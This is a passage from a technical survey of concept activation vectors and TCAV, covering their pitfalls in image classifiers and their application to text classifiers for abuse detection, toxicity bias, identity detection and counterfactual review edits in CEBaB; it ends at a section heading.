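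### Entanglement in trained networks

Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV entangled with a second concept if every picture of that second concept lies further along the CAV than every picture without it. In practice, they look for entanglement using the cosine similarity between CAVs. They trained networks on three versions of the Elements dataset. In the first, colour and shape were independent. In the second, only triangles could be red. In the third, all triangles were red and nothing else was. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity in the first network and a small one in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

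The researchers then ran TCAV on the class "striped triangles". In the first network, only "stripes" and "triangle" scored high at several layers. In the second, "red" scored high too. This network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues think it is unlikely to use red and call the score misleading. But in the second version, any object that is both striped and red is a triangle, so a network could use red as an extra clue without making mistakes. Pictures of striped red squares would better test whether the network uses red or the score is misleading.

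CAVs for mutually exclusive concepts, such as red, green and blue, often pointed partly away from each other. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network has encoded the fact that an object has only one colour, so the "red" CAV also means "not green" and "not blue". The reference examples alone could produce the same pattern. Suppose the network represents the three colours by perpendicular vectors r, g and b of equal length, and all three are equally common in the reference set. The difference of means for red is then

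r − (r + g + b)/3 = (2r − g − b)/3

This vector points away from green and blue, and its cosine similarity with the corresponding vector for green is −0.5. For k colours, the similarity is −1/(k − 1), which gives −0.2 for the six colours in the standard version of Elements. The negative similarities were indeed weaker in that version.

They recommend checking whether related concepts have the expected similarities, and remembering that a high score for one concept may come from another entangled with it. Language models have the same problem. *From Stories to Features* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.943 between the vectors for warmth and empathy in the model Qwen3-8B, while the median similarity between warmth and the other 1,035 concepts was 0.163. For every concept, the distance to the nearest other vector was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise, so the warmth and empathy vectors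 are distinct, and sampling noise doesn't explain how close they are.

### What accuracy leaves open

A classifier can detect a concept fairly accurately even when none of its training pictures show that concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained an ordinary classifier for "horse" on activations from ResNet-50. They ran it on pictures without horses and kept 50 that it wrongly labelled as horses. They then trained a second classifier to separate these 50 from other pictures without horses. Across 148 concepts, classifiers trained in this second way averaged 74% accuracy at detecting the real concept, compared with 81% for ordinary classifiers and 50% for guessing.

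The CAVs from the two types of classifier had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the CAVs of two related concepts, "sink" and "toilet". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues infer that ordinary CAVs rely heavily on things that accompany the concept. This inference is less secure than the accuracy result, because the 50 pictures were the ones that lay far along the first CAV. A classifier trained on them would find a similar direction even if the first CAV were right. The images that the researchers generated to match each CAV are better evidence. Those for "car" also showed roads and vegetation.

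A classifier may correctly learn a concept that the network's task doesn't require, as *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) confirmed in synthetic tests. A probe can also learn arbitrary labels. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a check by Hewitt and Liang, who gave every word a random label and trained a probe to predict these labels. In a later comparison by Voita and Titov, a probe reached 97.5% accuracy on real linguistic labels and 91.9% on random ones. The two cases differed far more in how compactly the probe could encode the labels, which took 85 kilobits for the real labels and 470 for the random ones. Neither measure shows whether the network uses the information.

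### Different pictures, different vectors

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how much a CAV depends on the dataset used to compute it in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They computed CAVs for 32 concepts in a ResNet-18 scene classifier, once with pictures from ADE20k and once with pictures from Pascal. The CAV classifiers worked well on both datasets, on average ranking a picture with the concept above one without it 92% of the time for ADE20k and 88% for Pascal.

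The two vectors for the same concept nevertheless had a mean cosine similarity of only 0.087. (The paper's text gives 0.078, which is the median.) The highest was 0.267, for "ceiling", and "rock" had −0.024. Many of the pairs were hardly more alike than two random directions, which would typically have a similarity of about 0.04 in absolute value in a layer with 512 activations.

The collections show the concepts at different rates and in different settings. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures but 0.5% of those from ADE20k. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to be close-ups of a person or animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

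Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the directions of CAVs rather than TCAV scores. Two CAVs can differ a lot and still share the concept, since each classifier also subtracts the noise in its own examples. They also tested a simpler method, which explains a class by the concepts that best predict it, and its explanations differed greatly between datasets. The leading concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal.

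The researchers recommend using pictures that resemble the network's training data. To measure the resemblance, they retrained the network's last layer on each collection to reproduce the original network's predictions. The retrained network matched those predictions for 75.7% of the ADE20k pictures and 63.7% of the Pascal pictures, so neither collection closely resembles the training data.

Their comparison covers a single network, but later experiments that varied the examples in other ways suggest the same. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin cancer classifier on pictures without a certain artefact, the outline of a microscope lens. They then tested it on collections in which they had added the artefact to more and more of the melanomas, raising its correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. Importance scores based on CAVs stayed high and changed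 from one collection to the next, although the network was the same. The researchers' method, which divides the variation in a layer's activations among all the concepts and classes at once, attributed less than 1% of it to the artefact in the last two layers. They take the correct answer to be zero because the network never saw the artefact in training. That assumption is reasonable for learned shortcuts, but an unfamiliar object can still affect a network's output.

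A CAV also depends on its reference examples. Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma and built CAVs for features that dermatologists look for, such as regular or irregular blood vessels. With random skin pictures as reference examples, the CAV classifiers were only 50–65% accurate. Accuracy rose to 60–75% with pictures that lacked the feature, but the CAV for regular vessels was then more similar to the one for irregular vessels than to any other, although the two should be opposites. Both CAVs used the same reference pictures, and both sets of concept examples show vessels, so each CAV may partly have captured the presence of vessels.

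With either reference set, many TCAV scores agreed across layers, and the scores for atypical and irregular features were high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. Nicolson and colleagues still reject both sets of scores because they don't believe the CAVs represent the intended concepts. A result that makes medical sense is therefore not enough to validate a CAV.

### Layers that disagree

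Let g be the function that turns the activations a of one layer into those of a later layer. Nicolson and colleagues call a vector v₁ at the first layer and a vector v₂ at the later one consistent if

g(a + v₁) = g(a) + v₂

for every input. A step along v₁ must always have the same effect as a step along v₂. A ReLU is enough to prevent this. If v₁ adds 1 to an activation of 2, the value after the ReLU also rises by 1, but if the activation is −3, the value stays at zero. The researchers prove that consistent vectors exist only if g is a linear function plus a function that repeats itself with every step of v₁, which is very unlikely in a real network.

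The distance between the two sides of the equation for "striped" in ResNet-50, measured with small steps, was smaller for CAVs than for random directions. It wasn't zero, even when v₂ was adjusted to minimize it.

TCAV doesn't need consistency for steps of this size, since it uses only infinitesimal ones. But a related problem remains. By the chain rule, the sensitivity at the earlier layer is

S(x) = ∇h(g(a)) · (Jv₁)

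where J is the matrix of derivatives of g at a, and h now maps the later layer to the logit. Testing v₁ at the earlier layer is therefore the same as testing Jv₁ at the later one, and Jv₁ usually changes from picture to picture. The later layer's own CAV is a single fixed direction, so the two scores can differ even if neither CAV contains an error.

In one Elements network, the concept "cross" raised the logit for "solid red squares" at one layer and lowered it at the next, though the classifiers were more than 93% accurate at both. In ResNet-50, "striped" raised the logits for "tiger" and "leopard" at the last layer tested but appeared to have no effect at earlier layers, though the classifiers were at least 96% accurate. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that CAVs at different layers capture different parts of a concept. Images generated from the "car" CAVs support this, showing box-like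 shapes at earlier layers and recognisable sections of cars at later ones.

To find out how common such conflicts are, they calculated

consistency = |2p − 1|

where p is the share of layers whose score is above the average for random CAVs. The result is 1 if all layers agree on the direction of the effect and 0 if they are evenly split. The mean was 0.87 for 96 combinations of concept and class in ResNet-50 and 0.84 for Elements. Eight independent coin tosses would give about 0.27, so the layers usually agreed. Still, 14% of the combinations in ResNet-50 and 23% of those in Elements scored 0.5 or less, which means that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

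Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found another reason to do so. At most layers of ResNet-50, moving the activations towards "dog" raised the output for dog breeds, but several late layers showed no clear effect, so an analyst who tested only one of those would have missed an obvious connection.

Another approach, proposed in *GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), is to combine the CAVs from different layers into one representation. *GCAV* reports that this makes TCAV scores vary much less between layers and improves robustness to deliberate manipulation, to which concept-based explanations are vulnerable. But if the layers respond to different parts of a concept, forcing them to agree hides that difference.

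### Where the concept appears

TCAV usually flattens a convolutional layer's grid of activations into one list, so the CAV has separate weights for every position. If all the striped examples have their stripes on the left, the CAV can represent "stripes on the left" instead of stripes in general. Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV spatially dependent if pictures with the concept in one place always lie further along it than pictures with the concept in another.

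To check for this, they reshape the CAV into the grid and calculate the length of the weight vector in each cell. A 7-by-7 grid gives a map of 49 values. They recommend inspecting this map because cells with values near zero contribute almost nothing to the TCAV score. When the examples showed a concept only on one side, the map was close to zero on the other. With ordinary pictures of stripes, each CAV had its own uneven pattern, but the average over 30 CAVs was uniform.

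Because of this property, CAVs can be used to test whether a network is translation invariant, meaning that its output doesn't depend on where an object appears. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network with classes such as "striped triangles on the left" and tested it with separate CAVs for each side. The CAVs for stripes and triangles on the left scored high, while the scores for those on the right often didn't differ significantly from those of random CAVs. The network was therefore not translation invariant for these concepts, as intended. The same test gave smaller differences in a vision transformer.

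If a concept's position in the image doesn't matter, the analyst can remove it by summing each channel's activations over the whole grid before training the classifier, which gives one weight per channel. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that CAVs for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor scene. CAVs trained on the summed activations relied on them much less, and their TCAV scores for "dog" were closer to 0.5 for unrelated classes. But such CAVs can no longer distinguish left from right.

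### Separating related concepts

The most direct remedy for entanglement is to choose examples that differ only in the concept. For instance, an analyst can compare the red triangles, at (1, 1), with green ones, at (1, 0). The triangle cancels out and the CAV is (0, 1). This is a relative CAV, and it would also suit the regular and irregular blood vessels. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) similarly advises that, when finding the direction of a confounder, all the examples should usually come from the same class, so that the features of the class don't enter the vector.

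The training examples don't have to be perfectly balanced. In controlled tests, *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that probes identified concepts about equally well until the correlation between two concepts in the training data exceeded 0.5. Beyond that, they did worse.

Where suitable pictures are scarce, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues adjust the CAVs instead, in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025). They start with CAVs computed as differences of means for many concepts and add a penalty for every pair that isn't perpendicular. In one test, they generated pictures of birds in which each type of beak came with a particular tail 70% of the time. The CAVs became almost perpendicular and still separated pictures with and without each concept nearly as well as before. If the penalty is too strong, however, the CAVs become perpendicular but have little to do with the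 concepts. Some overlap between concepts may also be real. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of toxicity and negative sentiment, since toxic text is usually negative.

Perpendicular CAVs also may not match their intended concepts. If red and triangles always occur together in the examples, the penalty could turn the two identical CAVs into (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both directions separate the examples perfectly, so the analyst would need at least one red square or green triangle to tell which one represents red.

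## How is TCAV applied to transformers that classify text?

A transformer that classifies text has one logit per class, so analysts can calculate its TCAV scores as they would for an image classifier. Text also makes it easier to isolate a concept, because an analyst can change a single word in a sentence. In an example from PAIR, an analyst uses LIT, the group's tool for inspecting models, to test a BERT classifier that rates film reviews as positive or negative. The analyst takes all sentences containing "actor", replaces the word with "actress", and computes a relative CAV from the original and edited sentences. The result is not significant, so it gives no evidence that the classifier treats the two words differently.

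Most concepts don't depend on a single word. The analyst has to decide what kind of text shows the concept, which of the transformer's many activations represent that text, and what to compare it with.

### Words, templates and passages

The simplest concept examples are lists of words. A Captum text tutorial defines "positive adjectives" with short phrases such as "so good" and "love it". It extends each phrase to seven tokens with full stops and padding, because the model, a small convolutional network rather than a transformer, takes inputs of that length. The phrases appear at different positions so that the CAV doesn't depend on their position.

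A template places the word in a sentence, such as "They are terrible." All examples then have the same grammar and almost the same length, but the result may hold only for this type of sentence.

Whole sentences or passages from real texts are closer to what the classifier normally receives, but they also have topics, styles and opinions of their own. For the concept of acting, the LIT guide uses the 28 review sentences that contain "acting", "actor" or "actress". The score for positive sentiment is about 0.91, well above LIT's baseline for randomly chosen sentences. PAIR recommends at least 15 examples per concept and warns that if every review mentioning music is enthusiastic, the "music" CAV will also capture enthusiasm. Likewise, if reviewers mention actors mostly to praise them, the 0.91 may come from the praise.

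### One vector for each text

Texts differ in length, but computing a CAV requires the same number of activations from each one. BERT and similar models put a classification token at the start of every input, and their output layer uses only this token's final activations. The CAV can be computed from these same activations. In a model of the usual size, there are 768 of them, however long the text is.

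LIT's example uses this vector too, and PAIR recommends using the layer closest to the prediction. But if only linear operations follow that layer, each CAV's TCAV score can only be 0 or 1, as in the last block of ResNet-50. An earlier layer avoids this problem, but the classification token's vector may not yet contain all the relevant information there.

Another option is to average the activations of all tokens. The average has a fixed size at every layer, but it can dilute a concept that appears in only one word of a long passage.

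Analysts can also keep the tokens in order and pad short texts to a fixed length. With 512 tokens, this gives 393,216 coordinates. The CAV then has separate weights for each position, as it does for a flattened grid of image activations. If the concept examples are short phrases and the reference texts are long, the linear classifier can separate them by the amount of padding, in which case the CAV largely represents short text rather than the intended concept.

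The gradient determines which tokens affect the TCAV score, whatever the CAV represents. At the last layer, the output depends only on the classification token, so the gradient for every other token is zero. A CAV from averaged tokens can still give a score at this layer, but the score measures the effect of moving the classification token in a direction computed mostly from other tokens.

### What to compare the text with

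The obvious counterpart to random pictures is random text from the classifier's own domain. Captum's tutorial instead uses five sets of lines from poems and trains one CAV against each. The poems are a poor match for the positive examples, which consist mostly of full stops, so a linear classifier could separate the two without any information about sentiment. The printed sample of positive adjectives also includes a negative one, "grotesque".

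The tutorial computes both the share of positive sensitivities and the magnitude version at two layers, then applies the same t-test as Captum's image tutorial. It tests only three favourable sentences and three unfavourable ones, so each share can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The concept scores high for the favourable sentences and relatively low for the unfavourable ones. But the network has a single output for both kinds, so a low score, taken literally, means that a step towards positive adjectives would make a bad review look worse. The example is a useful guide to the software but weak evidence about the network.

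As with pictures, reference texts work better when they differ from the concept examples only in the concept. If the concept examples are abusive tweets about COVID-19, better reference texts would be harmless tweets about COVID-19 of similar length. The sample of reference texts also affects how much scores vary from run to run. Wenkmann and Garreau measured this variation for BERT.

### Leaving out the reference text

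Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022), in *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, found that the choice of random tweets affected their trained CAVs so much that they could not reproduce their results. They therefore used no reference texts and computed each CAV as the average of the classification token's activations for a few concept examples.

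This is different from the difference of means, because nothing is subtracted. If m_C is the mean activation of the concept examples, m_N that of ordinary texts and g the gradient, the sensitivity is

g·m_C = g·m_N + g·(m_C − m_N)

The second term is the sensitivity that the difference of means would give before scaling to length 1. The first is an offset unrelated to the concept. If the offset is −2, a concept that contributes +1 has a total sensitivity of −1 and counts as negative, although it raises the logit compared with ordinary text. With this offset, only a concept that contributes more than 2 counts as positive.

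The offset was negative in the researchers' experiments. CAVs from random tweets had an average score of 0.00, whereas ordinary random CAVs would score about 0.5. A score near 1 is therefore strong evidence that the concept raises the logit more than ordinary text does. A score of 0 could mean that the concept lowers the logit, doesn't affect it, or raises it too little to overcome the offset.

### Old classifiers and new abuse

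Nejadgholi and colleagues wanted to know whether classifiers trained before the pandemic could recognise anti-Asian abuse related to COVID-19. They trained classifiers based on RoBERTa, a version of BERT with improved training, on four datasets. Wiki (43,737 Wikipedia comments for training) and Founta (62,103 tweets) covered general abuse from before the pandemic. EA (16,000 training tweets) and CH (2,319 tweets) contained tweets about the pandemic. Only 8% of the abusive tweets that the researchers checked in EA were explicit, meaning that someone could recognise the abuse without knowing about COVID-19, compared with 85% in CH.

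The older classifiers did better on explicit abuse. The Wiki classifier ranked an abusive tweet above a harmless one 74% of the time in CH and 64% of the time in EA. The Founta classifier did so 73% of the time in CH and 69% in EA.

To explain the gap using TCAV, the researchers collected 100 tweets for each of six concepts. They calculated 1,000 CAVs per concept, each from five randomly chosen examples. As inputs, they used 2,000 random tweets instead of members of the abusive class, and reported that this made little difference. The table shows the average scores for "abusive", with dashes for concepts whose examples were part of the classifier's training data.

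| Classifier | Random tweets | COVID-19, not hateful | Explicit anti-Asian abuse | Implicit abuse from EA | Implicit abuse from CH | General hate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wiki | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Founta | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| EA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| CH | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | 0.35 | – | 0.21 |

Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude that the older classifiers are sensitive only to the explicit form of the new abuse, and that a classifier needs implicit examples in its training data to recognise the implicit form. The scores broadly support this, but the two sets of implicit tweets gave different results. The researchers treat scores of 0.19 and 0.32 as showing no sensitivity because their t-test found no significant difference from random tweets. Yet with 1,000 CAVs for each concept and a standard deviation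 of 0.44, an ordinary t-test comparing 0.32 with 0.00 would give a t of about 23, a highly significant difference. The conclusion is better supported for the implicit tweets from EA.

The standard deviations also affect how the averages should be read. For general hate and the Wiki classifier, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.41. The largest possible standard deviation for that average is 0.43, so most CAVs must have scored close to 0 or 1. About three quarters of the groups of five hateful tweets therefore gave a CAV that raised the logit for almost all inputs. The effect of a given CAV hardly differed between inputs, which suggests that the layers after the classification token were nearly linear.

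### Choosing new training data

The researchers then turned TCAV into a measure for single texts, the *degree of explicitness*. They averaged the activations of a new text with those of two explicitly abusive tweets and calculated the TCAV score of the result. They repeated this with other explicit tweets and averaged the scores. The score stays close to 1 if the new text is explicit and drops if it is implicit or harmless.

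For both older classifiers, the degree of explicitness was distributed differently for explicit and implicit abuse, but the classifiers' confidence in their predictions did not distinguish the two. Nejadgholi and colleagues therefore added the EA tweets with the lowest degree of explicitness to the Wiki training data. They compared this method with the usual one of adding the tweets with the lowest confidence. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of abusive texts found with the share of flagged texts that were abusive (1 is perfect).

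| Tweets added to Wiki | F1 on EA | F1 on CH | F1 on Wiki |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| 3,000 with the lowest degree of explicitness | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 4,000 with the lowest confidence | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| All of the EA training data | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

Choosing by explicitness was better on EA for every number of added tweets from 1,000 to 6,000, except 5,000, where the methods were about equal. The researchers used the EA test set to pick the best size for each method, so both results look somewhat better than they would on new data.

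It is less clear that the improvement required TCAV. Because the CAV is an average, its sensitivity is one third of the sum of the sensitivities for the two explicit tweets and the new text. If the layers after the classification token were linear, the new text's term in that sum would equal its own "abusive" logit minus a constant. The degree of explicitness would then rise and fall with the classifier's abuse score. Confidence differs from the abuse score because it is also high when the classifier wrongly labels subtle abuse as harmless with high probability. Selecting the tweets with the lowest abuse scores would take less computation, and comparing this approach with the researchers' method would show how much the CAVs contributed.

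### Sentiment and identity in a toxicity classifier

*Towards Procedural Fairness* (Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues, 2022) applies the same averaging method to study bias, testing how a public toxicity classifier uses sentiment. The developer trained the classifier, a RoBERTa model, on about 1.8 million online comments and tried to reduce its bias against comments that mention identity groups.

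The researchers defined five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive, and put 100 common adjectives for each level in the template "They are ___." They computed 100 CAVs per level, each an average of 50 sentences, and used 1,000 random tweets as inputs. For the class "toxicity", the average score was 0.87 for very negative adjectives, 0.47 for negative ones and 0 for the other three levels. For "insult", the scores were 0.92, 0.77 and 0. Classes such as "threat" and "obscene" were not sensitive to sentiment, which is plausible because they depend on other features. A concept made of profanities scored 0.88 for toxicity and 0.75 for obscenity, and random tweets scored 0.

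They also changed the text. Adding "They are terrible." to "I saw these people." raised the probability of toxicity from 0.01 to 0.56, while adding "They are wonderful." left it at 0.01. When added to many random tweets, very negative sentences raised this probability by 0.22 on average, negative ones by 0.12 and the others by at most 0.01. This order matches the TCAV scores. However, adding a separate sentence is easier than changing one aspect of an existing text. The restaurant reviews in the CEBaB dataset allow the latter.

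The researchers then mixed very negative and very positive adjectives in one concept. Adding these sentences raised the probability of toxicity by 0.11, almost as much as the negative adjectives did, but the TCAV score was only 0.01. They conclude that TCAV can detect whether the classifier has learned a concept as a coherent feature. A simpler explanation is that opposite examples cancel out when their activations are averaged, so the low score doesn't test what the classifier has learned. The averaged activations give a vector for something like neutral sentiment, and neutral adjectives score 0. Averaging the effects of the two groups of sentences instead gives about (0.22 − 0.01) / 2 = 0.105, close to the measured 0.11.

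The main experiment replaced "They" with the names of seven identity groups, and with "These people" and "These things" for comparison. The table shows some of the scores for toxicity.

| Subject of the sentence | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| These things | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| These people | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
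| Immigrants | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |
| Muslims | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Gay people | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Black people | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Even very positive sentences about Muslims, gay people and Black people usually gave vectors that raised the toxicity logit. The classifier had the opposite problem with sentences about disabled people, where it hardly responded to negative adjectives. The sentences in each column differ only in their subject, so neither the adjectives nor the grammar can explain the gap. Some identity terms therefore push the classifier towards "toxic", despite the earlier work on its bias.

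It doesn't show that the classifier gives less weight to sentiment for these groups, which the researchers would consider unfair in itself. If an identity term raised the sensitivity by the same large amount at every level of sentiment, all five scores could be close to 1 even though sentiment had exactly the same effect as for "These people". The sizes of the sensitivities would distinguish these two cases, but the scores depend only on their signs. The researchers suggest adding positive comments about the affected groups to the training data, as well as very negative comments about disabled people. They acknowledge that they tested only one type of sentence.

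### Detecting identity in text embeddings

The researchers wrote the sentences in these experiments, so they knew the identity terms. In ordinary text, an analyst first needs to detect whether a passage mentions a group or was written in that group's dialect. In *Evaluating Concept Discovery Methods for Sensitive Attributes in Language Models* (2025), Schröder, Schulz and Hammer trained CAVs to detect this with logistic regression. They used the CAVs only as detectors on the vectors that language models produce for whole texts, so they report no TCAV scores.

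The detectors worked well only on the type of text they were trained on. For gender in short biographies, the F1 score was 0.91 with training examples from the same dataset, but 0.45 with examples from another. Random guessing would give about 0.5 if the two genders are about equally common. On online comments labelled for several identity groups, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.23. CAVs trained on mentions of race were almost useless for recognising African American English in tweets, with an F1 score of 0.08. This is understandable because a text can mention a group without being written in its dialect, although both tasks might be labelled "race".

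Averaging activations over all tokens also gave better detectors than using the classification token's activation. These models had not been trained further for classification, so there was little reason for the classification token to summarise gender or religion. The result may not hold for a toxicity classifier, whose output depends on that token.

Schröder and colleagues also tried a method that needs no labelled texts. They averaged the embeddings of words for each group and subtracted the mean over all groups. This method was slightly less accurate overall, but it worked better for marginalised groups than for majority groups. CAVs did best on the groups with the most examples. None of the methods was convincing without further work. An analyst who trains a gender CAV on biographies and uses it in TCAV on tweets should first check that it detects gender in tweets.

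### Weighting tokens by attention

A single vector per text hides which words carry the concept. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, the same three researchers who studied faulty probes in *Probing the Probes*, calculate the sensitivity for each token separately. They train a logistic regression on the activations of individual tokens, so the CAV v has as many coordinates as one token. For token i, the weighted sensitivity is

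S_i(x) = w_i (g_i·v)

Here g_i is the gradient of the logit with respect to token i's activations, and w_i is the attention weight from the classification token to token i at that layer, averaged over the layer's attention heads. The sensitivity of the whole input is the mean of the S_i. The T-TCAV score is the share of inputs for which this mean is positive.

Attention weights can change the sign of an input's total sensitivity. If two tokens have sensitivities of 0.3 and −0.2, their unweighted sum is 0.1, so the input counts as positive. With attention weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the sum is 0.06 − 0.16 = −0.10, and the input counts as negative.

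Eggen and colleagues add the weights because, in later layers, sensitivity to a concept spreads over the whole input while attention concentrates on a few tokens. They think the weights restore information about which tokens matter. But the gradient already includes the effect of attention in all later layers. The unweighted sum is the rate at which the logit changes when every token moves equally far along the CAV, while the weighted sum is the rate when tokens that receive more attention move further. Both are legitimate measures, but they measure different things, and the weighted sum isn't necessarily more faithful to the model.

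The researchers tested T-TCAV only on images, using a vision transformer that treats patches of a picture as tokens. They trained 50 relative CAVs per concept, each with 120 pictures of the concept and 120 of other concepts, and calculated scores for 200 pictures from each of four ImageNet classes. In most cases, the concept that fits the class best, such as stripes for zebras, had the highest score in the later layers. However, the concept "Siberian husky" had low scores for the class "dog sled", and the sensitivities were strongly negative where the dogs appeared, although Kim and colleagues had found huskies important for this class in older networks. In one picture of a dalmatian, the spots had positive sensitivities for "dotted", but in another, some spots had negative sensitivities.

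T-TCAV and ordinary TCAV gave different scores. Eggen and colleagues had no known right answer to check them against, so they don't claim that either is correct. T-TCAV has not yet been tested on text, and their text experiments concern another method, which uses attention to rate the importance of single tokens in BERT's predictions. On film reviews, masking the tokens this method ranked highest reduced the predicted class's output by 0.23 on their measure, compared with 0.22 for SHAP, a widely used but slower method, and 0.07 for a random ranking. This supports using attention together with gradients to rank words.

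### Shortcuts in cybersecurity classifiers

Marmello's master's thesis, *Using Explainability Methods to Uncover Shortcuts in Language Models* (2025), directly compares ways to represent a text. Marmello applied TCAV to two RoBERTa-type classifiers. One has six layers and identifies the programming language of a piece of code with over 99.9% accuracy. The other has twelve layers and sorts web requests into 21 categories, mostly types of attack. It performs poorly on new data, so he suspected that it had learned shortcuts.

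His concepts for the code classifier included comments and function declarations, with 300 examples for each CAV. His concepts for the web requests included internet addresses and "path traversal", a pattern such as "../" that attackers use to reach forbidden folders, with about 50 examples each. He cut all texts to the length of the longest concept example, padded them to the model's maximum length, or averaged their tokens. He ran each test 30 times.

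Cutting and padding gave similar scores. Averaging gave scores that changed more smoothly from layer to layer but, for the code classifier, varied more from run to run. Averaging was also the only method for which any concept differed significantly from random text at his strict threshold of p < 0.0001. Declarations of PHP functions scored close to 1 for the class "PHP" at every layer. These scores provide little evidence about shortcuts, because the examples were themselves PHP code and the CAV may have separated PHP from other languages by any of its features.

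To check the averaged CAVs, Marmello looked at the sensitivity of each token. At the last layer, only the classification token had a nonzero value, as it must. At earlier layers, the tokens with the highest sensitivity to "comment" were mostly outside comments, and one word inside a comment had a negative value. The "path traversal" concept did not highlight a request that clearly contained path traversal. He concludes that TCAV doesn't suit language.

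That conclusion is too broad for this evidence. A token can have a high sensitivity to a concept without containing it. The dot product of the activations and the CAV would have been the right check for whether the CAV detects comments. The lack of significant results is a more serious problem, but for the web requests it could also mean that a badly trained classifier doesn't use these concepts.

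LIME, a simpler method, did find a shortcut in the second classifier. It removes words at random and records how the prediction changes. It showed that the word "filename" pushed one request towards the "path traversal" category, although the request was a different kind of attack. When Marmello deleted the word, the classifier changed its answer, and he saw the same behaviour in other requests. TCAV could have found this only if he had already thought of "filename" as a concept. Work such as *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tries to avoid this limitation by learning candidate concepts from a classifier's activations, so people have to interpret the concepts instead of proposing them.

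## Do TCAV scores predict the effect of changing a text?

Text allows a check on TCAV that is rarely possible with photographs, because an analyst can rewrite a restaurant review so that the food is bad instead of good, leave the rest alone, and see how the predicted rating changes. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) collected thousands of such edits in *CEBaB* and used them to test six ways of explaining a classifier, including a version of TCAV, against a simple baseline.

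### The effect of one edit

One of their examples is the four-star review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." Changing only the opinion of the food gives "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter", which gets two stars.

The *individual causal concept effect* is the change in the model's output if the diner had spent the same evening with worse food and then written about it. Nobody can observe that second review, so the edited version takes its place. If p(x) is the list of probabilities that the model gives to the five star ratings for the original review x, and x′ is the edited review, the estimated effect is

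effect = p(x′) − p(x)

An explanation method has to predict this effect without seeing the edited review. The numbers below are invented to show the calculation.

| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, p(x) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Edited, p(x′) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Effect | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.07 | −0.47 | −0.18 |
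| Predicted effect | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.30 | −0.20 |

The method's error is the distance between the last two rows, averaged over all pairs of reviews. Abraham and colleagues use three distances:

- The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, here 0.23.
- The cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, here 0.02. It ignores size and compares only the pattern of rises and falls. A value of 1 means that the prediction is unrelated to the effect, and 2 means that it is the exact opposite.
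- The size error is the difference between the lengths of the two rows, here 0.69 − 0.49 = 0.20.

In this example, a method that always predicted no change would have an L2 distance and a size error of 0.69, the length of the true effect.

### Four aspects of a restaurant

CEBaB starts with 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Crowd workers edited them to change what they said about the food, service, ambiance or noise, bringing the total to 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled each aspect of each text as positive, negative or unknown (not expressed), and five gave the whole text a star rating. The majority label matched the goal of the edit in 99% of cases.

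Some edits still changed more than they should have. In one pair from a random sample, "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" is labeled negative about the ambiance, and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" is labeled as not mentioning it. The rating rises from one star to five, and in the dataset the whole rise counts as an effect of the ambiance.

The researchers trained BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and LSTM classifiers to predict the star rating. An LSTM is an older kind of network that processes a text word by word. The training set contained only one version of each review, so the classifiers couldn't learn the effects by comparing versions.

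When an edit changed the description of the food from negative to positive, BERT's predicted rating rose by 1.90 stars on average, close to the 1.84 stars in the workers' ratings. For service, it rose by 1.42 stars, compared with 0.98 for the workers. BERT therefore seems to give service more weight than people do, and a good explanation should reflect BERT's behaviour rather than people's.

### Turning TCAV into a prediction

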